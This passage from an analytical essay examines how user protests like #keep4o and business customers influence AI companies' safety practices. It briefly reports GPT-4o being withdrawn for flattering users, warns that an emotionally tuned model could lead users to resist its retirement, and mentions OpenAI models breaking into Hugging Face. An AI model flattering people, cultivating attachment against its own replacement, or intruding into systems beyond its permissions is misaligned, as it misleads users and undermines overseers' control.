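OpenAI made a faster and fuller concession to users who were defending a product than it did over the Pentagon contract. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, giving little warning and at first no way to keep the old model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

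There were safety reasons for moving people off GPT-4o. Its manner was very warm, and OpenAI had to withdraw one version in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some people depended on it as a companion or in place of a therapist, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since running fewer models is cheaper and simpler, so the dispute was only partly about safety.

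*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign. In 402 of them (27%), users expressed attachment to the model as something like a friend or partner. Many others complained that they had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and some said its sudden removal had hurt their business. Many objected to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

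The posts can't show how most users felt, because they come from people who cared enough to protest. They do show that the campaign's supporters were not just lonely people who had fallen in love with a chatbot, despite what some press coverage implied. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the common complaint that the newer models were colder and found that empathy had not changed. If so, part of what people missed may have been a familiar style.

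*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared early reactions across languages and cultures, argues that once many people are attached to a model, companies and governments will find it harder to change or withdraw that model. Companies may therefore keep such models running longer than they should. Rules would be easier to introduce before the attachment spreads.

The #keep4o users got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days, which counts as a changed practice on the ladder of outcomes. But OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026 despite another round of protests. The first campaign still got its main demand, unlike the Pentagon boycott, which got an amended clause.

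One reason is that OpenAI could easily meet the demand. It already had the model and could charge for access to it, whereas giving up the Pentagon contract would have meant losing a customer and angering the government. The protesters also knew what they had lost from their first conversation with GPT-5, but users probably won't notice if a company skips a safety test on their chatbot.

If users complain loudly when a company makes a model more cautious but hardly react when it weakens a safety policy, listening to them will tend to make the company less safe. This is a different danger from loyal users forgiving a broken promise, because these users were willing to fight the company, and in this case their loyalty to the product made a precaution harder to take.

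### What business customers respond to

A company that spends $5 million a year with an AI supplier gives it as much revenue as about 21,000 people who each pay $20 a month. Large customers also have lawyers and security staff who can ask for test results before signing a contract. These customers may therefore have more influence than consumers and be better able to judge what they are buying.

Business customers mostly have reason to use their influence to protect themselves. A bank wants a model that won't leak its clients' data or make unauthorized payments. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, any business that gave AI agents access to its systems had good reason to ask about controls. On such matters, the customer's interests match the public's. But a bank gains little by paying more to reduce the chance that somebody else uses the same model to make a biological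 weapon, because most of the benefit would go to strangers.

There is little direct evidence about whether businesses switch suppliers over safety. Axios reported that Claude was already growing quickly among businesses before the Pentagon dispute, and credited products designed for fast adoption by businesses. It also cited figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one connection. In February, the most used model there came from the Chinese company MiniMax, and twelve models ranked above any of OpenAI's. These developers can evidently switch models easily, and they use models from a wide range of companies, so price and performance probably matter more to them than safety promises.

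In the clearest case of a large customer reacting to a safety promise, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits and punished it for refusing. Other large customers could ask for a model that refuses less often during contract negotiations, and the public might never hear about it. The Pentagon's request for minimal refusals became known only because a news organization sued.

Business customers can also take longer to leave. A firm that has built its software around one model has to test a replacement, retrain staff and perhaps wait for a contract to end. The delay gives the firm time to complain first, as Hirschman hoped loyal customers would. But a supplier that knows the firm can't easily leave may not take the complaint very seriously.

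### Why users struggle to judge safety and to leave

Even some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees can't tell whether their company has kept all its safety promises, so a subscriber has little chance. She can compare two chatbots' answers in a few minutes, but she can't compare how carefully their makers tested them for dangerous abilities. Using them for longer won't teach her much about safety either, because a reckless company's chatbot may work well for years and annoy her less than an extremely cautious company's.

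Outside experts can help users by grading companies' safety frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did. But the best company got only about a third of the possible marks, so a user who relied on the grades would be choosing among companies that all did badly. She would also need to check again whenever a company revised its framework.

The QuitGPT campaign told people that switching would take ten seconds and that they would give up essentially nothing. That is true for people who ask a chatbot an occasional question, but much less true for the #keep4o users who had built their work around one model, or for anyone whose chatbot remembers years of conversations. Apptopia found that almost none of the heaviest users of AI apps stopped using them from one month to the next, while about half of the casual users did. These figures count people who gave up AI apps altogether, so heavy users may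 still switch between brands. But heavy users are the most likely to pay, so a boycott that attracts mostly casual users will have little effect on revenue.

Normal turnover among casual users also makes a protest hard to detect. Suppose an app has 1 million casual users and 500,000 of them leave in a normal month. If another 10,000 leave over a broken safety promise, departures rise by 2%, which the company could easily mistake for chance. About a quarter of the people who have stopped using AI apps return each month, so some of the protesters will probably be back before anyone notices that they left.

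Leaving one company may not help much either. Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of Google's Gemini also rose by 9% during the February boycott. Two months later Google signed its own classified Pentagon contract, on terms experts considered weaker than OpenAI's, so anyone who had switched to Gemini to avoid military AI would have had to switch again.

People can also think badly of AI companies and keep using their products. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that milestone while public opinion of AI was getting worse. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because one person's cancellation barely changes the danger from AI, for her or anyone else, but immediately deprives her of a tool she finds useful.

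Users therefore have a better chance of affecting a company's safety practices if they act together, make one specific demand and get journalists to report it. King found that established organizations attract more coverage than spontaneous groups do. It would also help if people who cancelled said which promise they wanted the company to keep, and that they would come back if it did.
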